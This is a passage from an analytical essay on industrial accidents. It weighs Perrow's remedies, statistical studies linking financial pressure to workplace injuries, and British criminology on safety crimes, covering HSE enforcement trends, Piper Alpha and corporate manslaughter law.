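Perrow's main remedy was to limit the harm any one failure could do. Chemical companies would store smaller quantities, and trains would carry less chlorine at a time and avoid big cities. He wanted New Orleans rebuilt on its higher ground at about a third of its former size, and he wanted Miami homeowners to pay the full price of hurricane insurance. Perrow (2011) also argued that spreading out the reactors at Fukushima would have greatly reduced the danger at a modest cost.

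A 2008 review in American Scientist objected that spreading people and infrastructure out only moves the risk elsewhere. This is sometimes true. Suppose one large plant has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. If ten small plants replace it, each with the same chance of an accident that would kill 100, the average number of deaths stays at ten a year. The worst single accident is much smaller, but the chance of at least one accident each year rises to almost 10 per cent. Dispersal would reduce deaths if large disasters overwhelm hospitals and rescuers, but increase them if small plants were less well run. Using less of a dangerous chemical avoids this problem because it removes some of the hazard.

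According to the review, Perrow also never defined vulnerability, relied heavily on newspapers and made factual errors, such as placing a South Carolina senator in Florida. These faults make the book less reliable on details but don't refute its main argument.

Perrow hoped that networks of small firms could replace some large companies. He compared the giant textile mills of nineteenth-century New England with the small firms around Philadelphia, which shared innovations. When one of the Philadelphia firms failed, its workers moved to another nearby. He wanted dangerous technology to have a similar modular structure, so that engineers could test each part separately and a failure in one would not spread to the rest.

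The textile firms are evidence that small firms can prosper, but they provide little evidence about whether small firms can handle hazardous technology safely. The National Academies found that smaller offshore operators struggle more with the cost of safety management and may have less guidance about rare disasters. A small firm also could not pay anything like BP's $67 billion. Breaking up a company may therefore weaken its political influence while leaving its successors less able to prevent an accident or compensate the victims.

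In his review of the book for Times Higher Education, *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (2007), Ben Wisner thought it failed to explain why power was becoming more concentrated. Perrow gave part of an answer in 2012, when he traced the difference between the textile industries of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania to state laws, which had favoured the accumulation of private capital in Massachusetts and investment in public services in Pennsylvania. Wisner also regretted that Perrow no longer talked of abandoning the most dangerous systems. In the column for Communications of the ACM, Perrow had proposed using competition law to break up the nuclear industry, because the plants could not be made smaller. By 2012 he was again saying that society should abandon existing nuclear plants.

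Most of these remedies need new laws, which the industries concerned would oppose. Perrow therefore wanted public funding of election campaigns, or at least strict limits on spending, so that politicians would depend less on corporate donors. In a review of Perrow, the security scholar Paul Stockton thought such reforms unlikely, but noted that the chemical industry's powerful lobby had just lost in Congress even without them. In 2007 both houses voted to let states set stricter rules for chemical plants than the federal government's, though they had not yet agreed on a final text when he wrote. Stockton suggested that supporters won the votes by presenting the measure as a matter of national security.

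In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Branscomb preferred to build trust between government and industry so that they would share more information. That could help companies that want to be safe but do not know enough about a danger. It would help less with companies like Northeast Utilities, whose executives already had the information and still cut maintenance.

### Does private ownership cause the problem?

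Perrow argued in 2011 that private firms have an incentive to resist regulation and often the power to do so. He wrote that Europe's nuclear plants, which are generally state-run, "appear to be safer" than the "privately owned, poorly regulated" plants in countries such as the United States and Japan. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of ownership from the effect of regulation. European regulators, for example, began to require filters on emergency vents after Three Mile Island, while American and Japanese regulators did not.

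France also had fewer reactor designs than the United States. In 1998 its public utility had three standard designs, compared with about 80 in the United States. Engineers who find a fault in a standard design can correct it in many plants at once, although the same fault can endanger all of them.

Regulators can also make private owners spend money on safety when the politics change. Von Hippel reports that safety upgrades after Fukushima will cost an average of about $40 million per reactor in the United States, $210 million in France and $640 million in Japan, where private companies own the reactors. Spending is only a rough guide to safety, and Japan had much more reason to worry about earthquakes, but the figures suggest that private ownership does not prevent strict regulation.

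Chernobyl is the most obvious problem for explanations that blame accidents on profit, because the Soviet state owned the plant. NASA and the US Air Force also had accidents, and neither had shareholders.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until 1975, shows how a public body can neglect safety for the sake of its other goals. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, *No Undue Risk*, safety research competed for money with more popular work on reactor development. When the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling in 1973, its staff lacked important research. Press reports claimed that the agency had harassed employees who wanted stricter standards. But the AEC did not simply serve the industry, since it eventually set rules so strict that one utility closed an old plant rather than comply.

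This kind of failure can therefore happen without a profit motive, though profit gives private owners a lasting reason to resist spending on safety. Production targets are present in more of the cases, but airlines have them too and are very safe. Unaccountable control seems a better explanation, because the people in danger at Chernobyl or Millstone had little power over those who ran the plants. This explanation also fits Perrow's power theory of organizations, from which he concluded that private organizations needed regulation and public ones needed representative government.

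This explanation can become circular if we call control unaccountable only after an accident. A better test is to ask beforehand whether an outside body can shut down a dangerous operation, whether its budget is secure, and whether its leaders would keep their jobs if they used that power. The NRC met only some of these conditions. Congress created it in 1975 to separate regulation from promotion, and gave its five commissioners staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. But Congress kept control of the agency's budget, which is how Domenici could threaten it.

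## Statistical evidence on financial pressure and accidents

People study Northeast Utilities and BP's Texas City refinery because something went badly wrong there. To find out whether financial pressure makes accidents more likely, researchers also have to look at companies that had no accidents.

Economists have studied how different kinds of financial pressure relate to accidents at airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants. Some looked at companies that were short of money. Others looked at companies whose managers were straining to meet a short-term target, or at plants that had passed to a different type of owner. Perrow's argument draws on all of these, although a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

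### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether an airline's operating margin, the share of its revenue left after operating expenses, predicted its number of accidents the following year. She used the records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Because the margin came from the year before the accidents, the cost of those accidents could not have produced a correlation between the two. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

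An airline had about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents when its margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of how much margins typically varied). At the accident rates of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer in every four million flights. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about 15 per cent to no reduction.

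Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years and found that the connection between profit and safety became stronger. This makes it less plausible that good managers account for both, with profits themselves having no effect on safety, although an airline can also change its managers.

The connection seemed strongest among airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the six largest. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA might supervise them more closely. Her accident data showed no increase in risk after the United States deregulated the airlines in 1978, which counts against Perrow's expectation that deregulation would make dangerous industries less safe.

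### Debt and injuries at work

Airline accidents are so rare that even thirty years of records leave a lot of doubt, but injuries at work are much more common. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American companies, which gave them 43,721 yearly records from individual workplaces. They expected injuries to rise after a company took on debt, because interest payments leave less money for maintenance, training and equipment.

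When a company's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, again one standard deviation, the injury rate at its workplaces was higher the next year by 5.6 per cent of the average. At a site with 1,000 workers, where about 41 would normally be injured each year, that is roughly two more injuries. The increase was 6.5 per cent for injuries that kept somebody off work for at least a day. Cohn and Wardlaw noted that the effect was larger than existing estimates of how much an inspection leading to a penalty reduces injuries.

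Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, but debt in later years did not, so the injuries probably did not cause the borrowing. Cohn and Wardlaw still warned against treating this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. Bad managers, for example, might both borrow too much and neglect their plants.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for occasions when companies gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at the time. Changes in the price of oil also gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses. In each case, they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results implied that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8 to 12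 per cent.

The oil comparison included only 150 affected workplaces, belonging to 19 companies. But the three events mostly affected different companies, so a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced similar results each time. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that its sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

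The study offers less support for the idea that owners profit from danger. Companies were worth 6.1 per cent less for each standard deviation increase in their injury rate. If injuries caused even part of this difference, shareholders lost money too. This result fits a company that cannot afford a worthwhile repair better than one that endangers its workers to enrich its owners.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) comes closer to Perrow's question about who is in control. Lenders attach conditions, called covenants, to their loans and gain influence over a company that breaks one. The researchers found that workplace safety deteriorated after such breaches and attributed this to pressure from lenders to cut costs. But companies that break covenants are often in financial trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lenders' influence from the effect of a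 lack of money.

Di Fan of the Australian National University also found that debt led companies to cut corners on safety, and warned in *Debt-laden firms are more likely to risk work safety* (2020) of a "myopic focus" at workers' expense. Companies without debt can also be short-sighted, and other researchers have studied short-sightedness separately.

### Forecasts, buyouts and booms

Investors watch closely whether a company's profits meet stock analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, reasoned that managers who only just met a forecast had probably strained to do it. They compared injuries at these companies with those at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably.

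*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their research, covers 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 American companies between 2002 and 2011. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or barely beat earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the rest, a difference of about five injuries a year at a site with 1,000 workers. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimate the increase at 5 to 15 per cent.

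The comparison helps rule out two simpler explanations. If a lack of money were responsible, injuries should have been most common at companies that missed their forecasts. If busy, growing companies had more accidents, injury rates should have been highest at companies that easily beat their forecasts. Companies that narrowly met their forecasts also had heavier workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can most easily postpone. The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel did not observe the managers' decisions. Some companies must have narrowly met their forecasts by luck, and the researchers could only infer that others had sacrificed safety to do so.

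Madsen found a similar pattern in accidents among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, reports that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal. For every 10 per cent that profits were above or below the goal, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that lower profits meant more accidents. The two studies cover different periods, and Madsen measured profits against a goal, while Rose used their actual level. An airline with no hope of reaching its goal may stop trying, but that is only a guess.

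If pressure from the stock market causes injuries, injury rates should fall when a company goes private. Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak later studied purchases by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually a good deal of borrowing. They found that injury rates fell after these purchases, and argued that going private relieves short-term pressure. The result is striking because the added debt should have raised injury rates. But private equity firms choose what they buy, and they may prefer companies whose operations are easy to improve.

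Financial pressure on safety can also increase when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices they do not set. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but also makes it more expensive to stop work. Suppose a mine produces $1 million of ore a day and saves $600,000 in costs by closing for a day of repairs. The closure reduces its profit by $400,000. If the price of ore rises by 20 per cent, the same closure reduces profit by $600,000, so the manager has a stronger reason to postpone it.

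Charles and colleagues found that injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose. When a mine received more cash without a price rise that encouraged it to produce more, injuries fell. The study covers a single industry, but it separates the effect of having more cash from the effect of having more reason to produce, which most of the other studies mix together. More cash improves safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw had found, but a mine can still become more dangerous when it is most profitable.

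### Reactors under new owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the change, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

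Hausman compared the change at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. Suppose emergency shutdowns fall from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. She would attribute only two of the four avoided shutdowns to the sales, because the other two would probably have been avoided anyway. This assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the sales. She also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology.

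Reactors with new owners had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors also produced considerably more electricity, which one might have expected to increase the risk. Hausman cautioned that the estimates were noisy because these events are rare.

Her explanation is that an independent owner loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stops. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so once a plant exists, the owner wants it running as much as possible. If a reactor earns $500,000 a day above its running costs, a fault that closes it for a month costs $15 million, and it is worth spending $1 million on maintenance that makes such a closure 7 percentage points less likely. A regulated utility could set its prices to cover its costs, so it had less reason to avoid closures. In this situation, pursuing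 profit can make a plant safer.

The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. So there is stronger evidence that the sales did no visible harm than that they helped.

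An owner who wants to avoid closures also has a reason to postpone a necessary closure. The operator of Davis-Besse did so while acid ate through the reactor's lid, and the plant had no emergency shutdowns during that time. Hausman thought that her result depended on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

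### Frequent injuries and rare catastrophes

Most of these studies count frequent events, but Perrow was mainly worried about rare ones, which can have different causes. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the leading causes of injury at American workplaces are contact with objects, falls and overexertion, and that the most common results include sprains, bruises and cuts. A company can prevent many of these injuries with better floors and slower forklifts without making a chemical reactor any less likely to explode. BP's managers at Texas City overlooked this difference when they took comfort from a low injury rate.

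The costs also fall on different people. A company pays for many ordinary injuries through insurance premiums, lost working time and lower morale, but it may escape much of the cost of a catastrophe. It might therefore spend sensibly on preventing injuries but far too little on preventing a disaster.

Frequent events are also easier to leave out of the records. Rose tried to support her accident results with reports of less serious incidents. Foreign flights had only 1 to 5 per cent of the reported incidents she would have expected on domestic routes, although her accident data suggested that they were more dangerous. She suspected that airlines were not reporting incidents abroad. She also pointed out that a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one, so a high number of reported incidents could be a sign of care.

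Counting catastrophes would avoid some of these problems, but they are too rare for the counts to reveal a change in risk. If the sale of 50 reactors had doubled the yearly chance of a meltdown at each, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of no meltdown at any of them over the next ten years. The increase would probably not have shown up in Hausman's comparison unless the neglect behind it had also caused more fires or shutdowns.

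A single event can also transform an industry's record. Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* that petrochemical plants had "contributed very little to human suffering", as disasters go, and that the deadliest accident, at a German plant in 1921, had killed 550 people. The book appeared in 1984, and the Bhopal leak followed that December.

Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) found that workplaces with more injuries before the pandemic had more COVID infections among their workers in 2020, even among workplaces owned by the same company. The virus was a new hazard, so a workplace's injury rate may reflect how well its managers protect people in general. But infections, like injuries, were common, and a factory that controls them well might still overlook a faulty valve. Cohn and his colleagues found no connection between infections and measures of financial strain, so a lack of money does not seem to weaken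 every kind of protection.

Similar difficulties affect tests of Perrow's original theory. In a study Perrow used in 1999, Frederick Wolf tested whether complexity and tight coupling predict releases of hazardous material at refineries. Refineries suit this test because they do similar work but differ in complexity. But a complex refinery also has more pipes and valves that could leak. To support Perrow, releases would have to increase faster than the number of parts, or come from several failures interacting. Perrow also expected normal accidents to be rare, so the number of small releases is weak evidence of how often a refinery will have a catastrophe.

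### Unequal support for different causes

The evidence is strongest for financial strain. Researchers using different methods have linked it to harm in airlines, factories and mines. The sudden gains and losses of cash come reasonably close to an experiment. The effects are modest, around 5 to 12 per cent, and mostly concern ordinary injuries. Both large studies of American workplaces excluded regulated utilities, so their results may not apply to nuclear plants.

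The evidence that managers' short horizons contribute to injuries is good but less direct, because researchers have not yet found a way to vary those horizons while leaving everything else about a company unchanged. Still, the rise in injuries around analysts' forecasts is hard to explain in other ways, and the private equity result also supports this explanation.

Ownership has the weakest support as a cause of harm. The reactor sales are a poor test of the profit motive, though they are often treated as one, because many of the utilities already had private shareholders, as Northeast Utilities did. The sales mainly changed how owners earned their profits. They also took place while the industry was consolidating, so the new owners may have benefited from experience at several plants. A proper test of private ownership would compare similar plants with and without shareholders under the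 same regulator.

None of these comparisons records what executives knew, so they cannot distinguish executive failure from the poor information that worried Reason. Insurance Journal (2022) reports on a study in which Wang and colleagues measured the quality of companies' internal information, using indicators such as the accuracy of their earnings forecasts. Companies with better information had safer workplaces, though the connection was weaker where local branches made more of the decisions. This supports Reason, but companies that forecast their earnings well may simply be better run in other ways.

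Caskey and Ozel's results offer some support for Perrow's concern with power. Among companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4 per cent lower in heavily unionized industries than in others, and nearly 5 per cent lower in states where insurance for injured workers cost employers more. Industries and states differ in many other ways, so neither comparison proves that unions or higher costs were responsible. But both are what one would expect if managers take fewer risks with workers who can resist, or whose injuries cost the company more.

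## Safety crimes and the criminological critique

Criminal law is another way to make injuries expensive for a company. British law requires employers to protect their workers, and those who fail to do so can be prosecuted. British criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that the authorities rarely use this law against companies, and that calling the results of law-breaking "accidents" makes it harder to see.

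### What counts as a safety crime

Tombs and Whyte (2007), in *Safety Crimes*, define a *safety crime* as a breach of law by an employer that causes, or could cause, sudden death or injury through work. They leave out illnesses that develop slowly, because the causes are much harder to prove. They include harm to members of the public, such as the passengers on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the people who lived near the plant at Bhopal.

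Tombs and Whyte argue that a safety crime can occur without anyone intending harm, because a company's structure, routines and unquestioned assumptions can produce a breach even if no individual in it is especially wicked. They admit that they call many acts crimes that no court has ever examined. If criminologists counted only convictions, they say, the authorities' choices about whom to prosecute would decide what criminologists study.

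Safety crime is potentially a very large category. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to do everything "reasonably practicable" to keep employees safe, so a missing guard or an untrained worker can be an offence before anyone gets hurt. Many of Reason's latent conditions would qualify. Safety crime is much broader than Perrow's executive failure, because it can occur without executives knowing about the danger. A true normal accident would usually not count, since the employer would have taken every reasonable precaution.

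However, the two sides often dispute what was reasonably practicable, so calling an untested case a crime assumes the answer. This affects estimates of how many safety crimes go unprosecuted. In *The Shifting Imaginaries of Corporate Crime* (2020), Tombs and Whyte put fatal injuries from work in the UK at 1,200 to 1,500 a year. They thought most were likely to involve a breach of the law, but only 80 to 90 a year, or around 6 per cent, led to a successful prosecution. The official count of deaths is far lower, partly because it leaves out workers killed on the roads, at sea and in the air. The police deal with the road deaths, so a low rate of prosecution under safety law is less surprising for those.

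### The political economy of a death at work

In April 1998 Simon Jones, a 24-year-old student, signed on for casual work with an employment agency in Brighton. He was claiming unemployment benefit and had to keep showing he was available for work. The agency sent him to unload cargo at Shoreham Docks for the Dutch company Euromin. He died within an hour of starting, when a crane's three-tonne grab closed around his head. The job required chains on a hook, but changing from a grab to a hook takes time and so costs money.

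A safety investigator would look at the grab and how the company trained and supervised its workers. Tombs (2007), in *A political economy of corporate killing*, also asks why a student with no experience was working there. Benefit rules pushed him to take the job, and a private agency made money by placing him in it. In the decades after the Second World War, the national Dock Labour Scheme would have kept him off the docks unless he had been certified as competent.

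Tombs applies the same reasoning to other deaths. Casual and subcontracted workers are easier to put in danger because they find it harder to refuse. Long chains of contractors make it harder to tell who is responsible. Competition sets norms for a whole industry, such as the "political economy of speed" that the sociologist W. G. Carson found in British offshore oil. Managers learn from weak enforcement how much danger the state will tolerate.

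Some official figures fit this account. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports in *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) that self-employed workers died at about three times the rate of employees over the previous five years. This is partly because many of them work in farming and construction, but their rate is generally higher within each main industry too. The comparison is only a rough guide to the effects of casual work, since a farmer who owns the farm is in a very different position from a student on the docks. Tombs also cites research showing that the safest workplaces have strong unions. Caskey and Ozel found something similar in America, though unionized workplaces differ from others in many ways.

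The long-term fall in worker deaths is harder for Tombs to explain. He blames deaths like Simon Jones's on the market reforms that replaced the post-war settlement, but HSE counted 495 worker deaths in 1981 and 217 in 2005/06, a period in which unions grew weaker and casual work spread. Many people also moved out of dangerous industries in those years, so deaths might have fallen further without the reforms. *A deadly consensus* (Tombs and Whyte, 2010) offers some evidence for Tombs's view. Rates of fatal and major injury rose by 31 per cent in manufacturing and 45 per cent in construction between 1981 and 1985, after a recession. But the same article calls the injury data so flawed as to be "virtually useless" for judging whether weaker enforcement has led to more harm, and it is hard to see why the data should be good enough to support the claim about the early 1980s.

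### Prosecutions fell, and so did deaths

*A deadly consensus* is mainly about enforcement under the Labour governments that took office from 1997. Ministers wanted to reduce what they called burdens on business. In 2005 the Hampton Review, set up by the Treasury, recommended cutting inspections across all British regulators by up to a third and giving companies more advice. HSE promised to follow the review's recommendations. It was losing staff anyway, with frontline inspectors falling from 1,508 to 1,333 between 2003 and 2008.

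Tombs and Whyte found that HSE's prosecutions halved between 1999/2000 and 2007/08, and its investigations of major injuries fell by 43 per cent between 2001/02 and 2006/07. The first figure slightly overstates the decline because 1999/2000 was a peak; prosecutions fell by 37 per cent if measured from 1997/98. Hansard's *Health and Safety Executive*, a ministerial answer in Parliament, confirms that prosecutions had risen from 1,490 in 1996–97 to 2,115 in 1999–2000, counting each offence separately.

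More recent figures count cases, so they look much smaller. Personnel Today's *Lower accident rate leads to fewer HSE prosecutions* gives 712 prosecutions for 2004–05. DWF's *HSE Statistics and Falling Prosecutions* (2022) reports a drop to 199 in 2020/21, the first full year of the pandemic. According to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), HSE reported 250 for the previous twelve months at its annual meeting in July 2026, and the number has not returned to earlier levels.

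| | Mid-2000s | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | 712 (2004–05) | 250 (year to July 2026) | Down 65 per cent |
| Enforcement notices | 8,445 (2004–05) | About 4,400 (2024/25) | Down 48 per cent |
| Average fine | £18,765 per case (2004–05) | About £140,000 per conviction (2024/25) | Up more than sevenfold |
| Worker deaths | 217 (2005/06) | 126 (2025/26, provisional) | Down 42 per cent |

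The average for 2024/25 comes from dividing the £33 million in fines that HSE reported by its number of convictions.

In 2005, HSE said that fewer accidents had led to fewer prosecutions. That can explain only part of the fall. If prosecutions had dropped in line with deaths since the mid-2000s, there would now be about 410 a year instead of 250. In 2019, HSE gave other reasons, including inexperienced inspectors and defence solicitors contesting more cases, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*.

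But the table is also evidence against a close link between prosecutions and deaths. The annual fall in worker deaths slowed only slightly, from about 3.3 per cent between 1981 and 2005/06 to about 2.7 per cent over the next two decades, when enforcement was collapsing. Perhaps the much larger fines made up for some of the missing prosecutions, or perhaps deaths would have fallen faster if HSE had kept prosecuting. National totals can't settle this because they don't show what would have happened if the prosecutions had continued.

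Injury figures are even harder to interpret. A union official quoted in the British Safety Council's *Prosecutions for safety breaches reach record low* pointed out that the reported injury rate in construction rose as prosecutions fell in 2018/19. But the rise was only 2 per cent, from 359 to 366 per 100,000 workers, and could easily be chance. The records also miss many injuries. Gordons' *HSE annual statistics 2024/25* (2025) gives 59,000 injuries reported under the official rules, compared with 680,000 that workers described in surveys, although many of the unreported injuries were probably too minor to require reporting.

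### Piper Alpha and the power to stop work

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded, and the explosion and fires killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, published his report in November 1990. He concluded that workers on the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and put a loose cover in its place. The night shift did not know this, and when another pump failed that evening, they started the first one and gas escaped. Cullen blamed the platform's permit-to-work system, the paperwork that should have told each shift which equipment was out of use, because staff had been following it carelessly. He also criticized Occidental's managers for being unprepared for a major fire and the government's inspectors for being superficial. Managers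 on neighbouring platforms connected to Piper Alpha by pipeline were slow to stop production.

All of this fits Reason's model well, but Tombs was more interested in why earlier warnings had achieved so little. He wrote before Cullen reported, relying on newspapers and the government's technical investigation. In *Piper Alpha*, he used the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of "distorted communication", which occurs when powerful people don't accept others as legitimate participants in a discussion. On this view, better reporting channels are not enough, because managers can receive a worker's warning and still feel entitled to disregard it.

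Much about the platform supported this. Only 37 of the 223 crew worked for Occidental. The rest worked for contractors, whose employees tended to have weak unions. Offshore workers feared that they would lose future jobs if they complained. Two union representatives had resigned from the platform's safety committee in 1983 because it was ineffective. In 1987 the platform produced an average of 167,000 barrels of oil a day, although its designers had intended 150,000.

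A former Occidental manager said that two men had smelled gas the day before the disaster. One, a welder, refused to light his torch, and a safety officer eventually let him off the job, but his refusal did not lead to an inquiry that might have protected everyone else. British workers, unlike Norwegian offshore workers, had no formal right to stop dangerous work. Occidental later said that reports of leaks had reached a foreman on the platform but nobody onshore. Tombs wanted safety representatives to have a legal right to make the company record their complaints, with a copy for HSE, so that managers could not claim afterwards that they had never heard about the problems.

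Low status does not explain every warning that Occidental ignored, since its own facilities engineering manager had reportedly written four months before the disaster that the platform's fire defences were useless. A right to stop work would not have helped the night shift, who did not know that the valve was missing. It might have helped earlier, if workers had used it to force an investigation of the leaks or the permit system.

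Regulations in 1989 let offshore workers, including contractors' employees, elect safety representatives, but did not let unions appoint them, as the law did onshore. Tombs had warned that representatives without union backing might do more harm than good. The authorities never prosecuted Occidental, but after Cullen's report the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to HSE. From 1992 each operator had to produce a "safety case", a document explaining how it would control its major hazards, and could not operate until HSE accepted it. A 1992 law protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal, and a 1993 law protected any employee who left work because of serious and imminent danger. These laws made it safer to refuse work as the welder had, but still gave nobody the power to halt the job for everyone.

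### Why large companies escaped manslaughter convictions

The owner of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), went on trial for manslaughter in 1990, along with seven individuals. The ferry had capsized at Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Before the disaster, captains had asked the company to fit lights on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were closed, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea.

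The judge accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. But under English law at the time, it was guilty only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. The prosecution could not combine the failings of several people to prove the company guilty. Responsibility for the ferry's safety was spread among so many managers that no single director had clearly been reckless about the doors. The judge therefore directed the jury to acquit the company and its more senior staff.

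This rule favoured large firms. In a company with one boss, the person who ignores a warning is likely to be the directing mind. The first English company convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was a small activity centre whose managing director had sent teenagers on a canoe trip in Lyme Bay, where four of them drowned. In a large company with many departments, one manager may know about the danger, another may control the money and a third may set the timetable. The rule also gave directors of large companies a reason to leave safety to someone more junior.

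Large companies could still face charges under ordinary safety law. In 1999 a gas explosion in the Scottish town of Larkhall killed a family of four. The homicide charge against Transco, which supplied the gas, failed for reasons much like those in the Zeebrugge case, but in 2005 a court fined the company £15 million under the 1974 Act. Prosecutors therefore already had a way to punish a big firm severely, but they lacked a way to convict it of killing people.

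The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to find one guilty director. A jury can convict an organization if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect, as long as senior managers played a substantial part in the failure. Jurors can therefore consider the conduct of several managers together. But the Act created no offence for individual directors. Tombs and Whyte complained that ministers had steadily weakened the Law Commission's 1996 proposal.

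The government expected 10 to 13 successful prosecutions a year. There have been only a few, and most of the convicted companies have been small or medium-sized. The first company convicted was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees, in 2011, after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. A company of that size could probably have been convicted under the old law. The new test still depends on what senior managers did, which remains difficult to prove in a large organization. Directors can also go to prison for manslaughter as individuals, or face charges under the 1974 Act if an offence resulted from their consent or neglect, but it is easier to connect the director of a small firm with the work that killed someone.

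### Do companies break rules on purpose?

The effect of prosecution depends on why companies break the rules. In 1984 the American political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three types of firm. Amoral calculators, which Vaughan had at first expected to find at NASA, break rules for gain, so a regulator should act like a police officer and make the penalty large enough to deter them. "Political citizens" generally obey the law but resist rules they consider unreasonable, and a regulator may do better by persuading them or changing the rule. Incompetent firms break rules because their managers do not understand their duties or cannot control their staff, and they need advice from a regulator.

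Frank Pearce and Tombs argued in the *British Journal of Criminology* in 1990 that regulators should treat companies in general as amoral calculators, because competition obliges companies to pursue profit whatever their managers are like. They thought researchers who studied inspectors at work had too readily adopted the inspectors' belief that most businesses are law-abiding and that persuasion should come first.

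Keith Hawkins, a leading scholar of how inspectors work, replied that his critics had set up an "Aunt Sally", a position made to be easily attacked. He and his colleagues had described how inspectors use persuasion, without implying that prosecution was never needed. Inspectors have limited time, face rules that are often vague, and must usually deal with the same company again. An inspector who prosecuted every breach would get through few workplaces and might lose the cooperation that gets hazards fixed.

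A rough calculation supports Hawkins's account of how companies behave. Suppose a company saves £50,000 a year by leaving a machine unguarded, and a conviction would bring a fine of £140,000. If the company considered only the fine, it would fit the guard only if it expected to be convicted at least once every three years or so. HSE wins fewer than 250 convictions a year in Great Britain, so if every company considered only fines, unguarded machines would be common. Most employers must have other reasons to comply, such as compensation claims, lost production, pressure from their workers or a sense of duty.

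In his paper on Piper Alpha, published in the same year as his article with Pearce, Tombs wrote that some accidents in the British chemical industry came from cutting costs, but that a significant number came more directly from managers' "incompetence or ignorance". He thought that preventing many of these would not reduce profits and might even raise them. He argued that managers might still resist, because giving workers a real say in safety would weaken managers' control over the workplace. This is closer to Perrow's view of power than the amoral calculator is, since these managers would give up money to keep control.

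Pearce and Tombs have a better case about policy. A regulator can prepare for calculating firms without believing that most firms are like that. The later British figures also suggest that persuasion is vulnerable to political pressure. Improvement notices, which give an employer time to put a problem right, are the sort of mild measure that Hawkins's inspectors would favour. Tombs and Whyte found that these notices fell by 44 per cent between 2002/03 and 2007/08, slightly more than prosecutions did, so HSE was not simply replacing punishment with persuasion.

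### Does punishment stop people reporting errors?

Safety scientists object to prosecution for a different reason. They argue that frightened people hide their mistakes. Reason wanted a "just culture", in which an organization punishes recklessness but not honest errors. The reporting schemes at British Airways and NASA depended on protecting the people who reported. A prosecutor who used such reports in court would undo that protection.

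This is a strong argument against punishing workers, but Tombs and Whyte define safety crimes as offences by *employers*. Fining Euromin for using a grab instead of a hook would not punish the docker who reported it. A safety regime can therefore protect people who report dangers and still penalize companies that ignore them.

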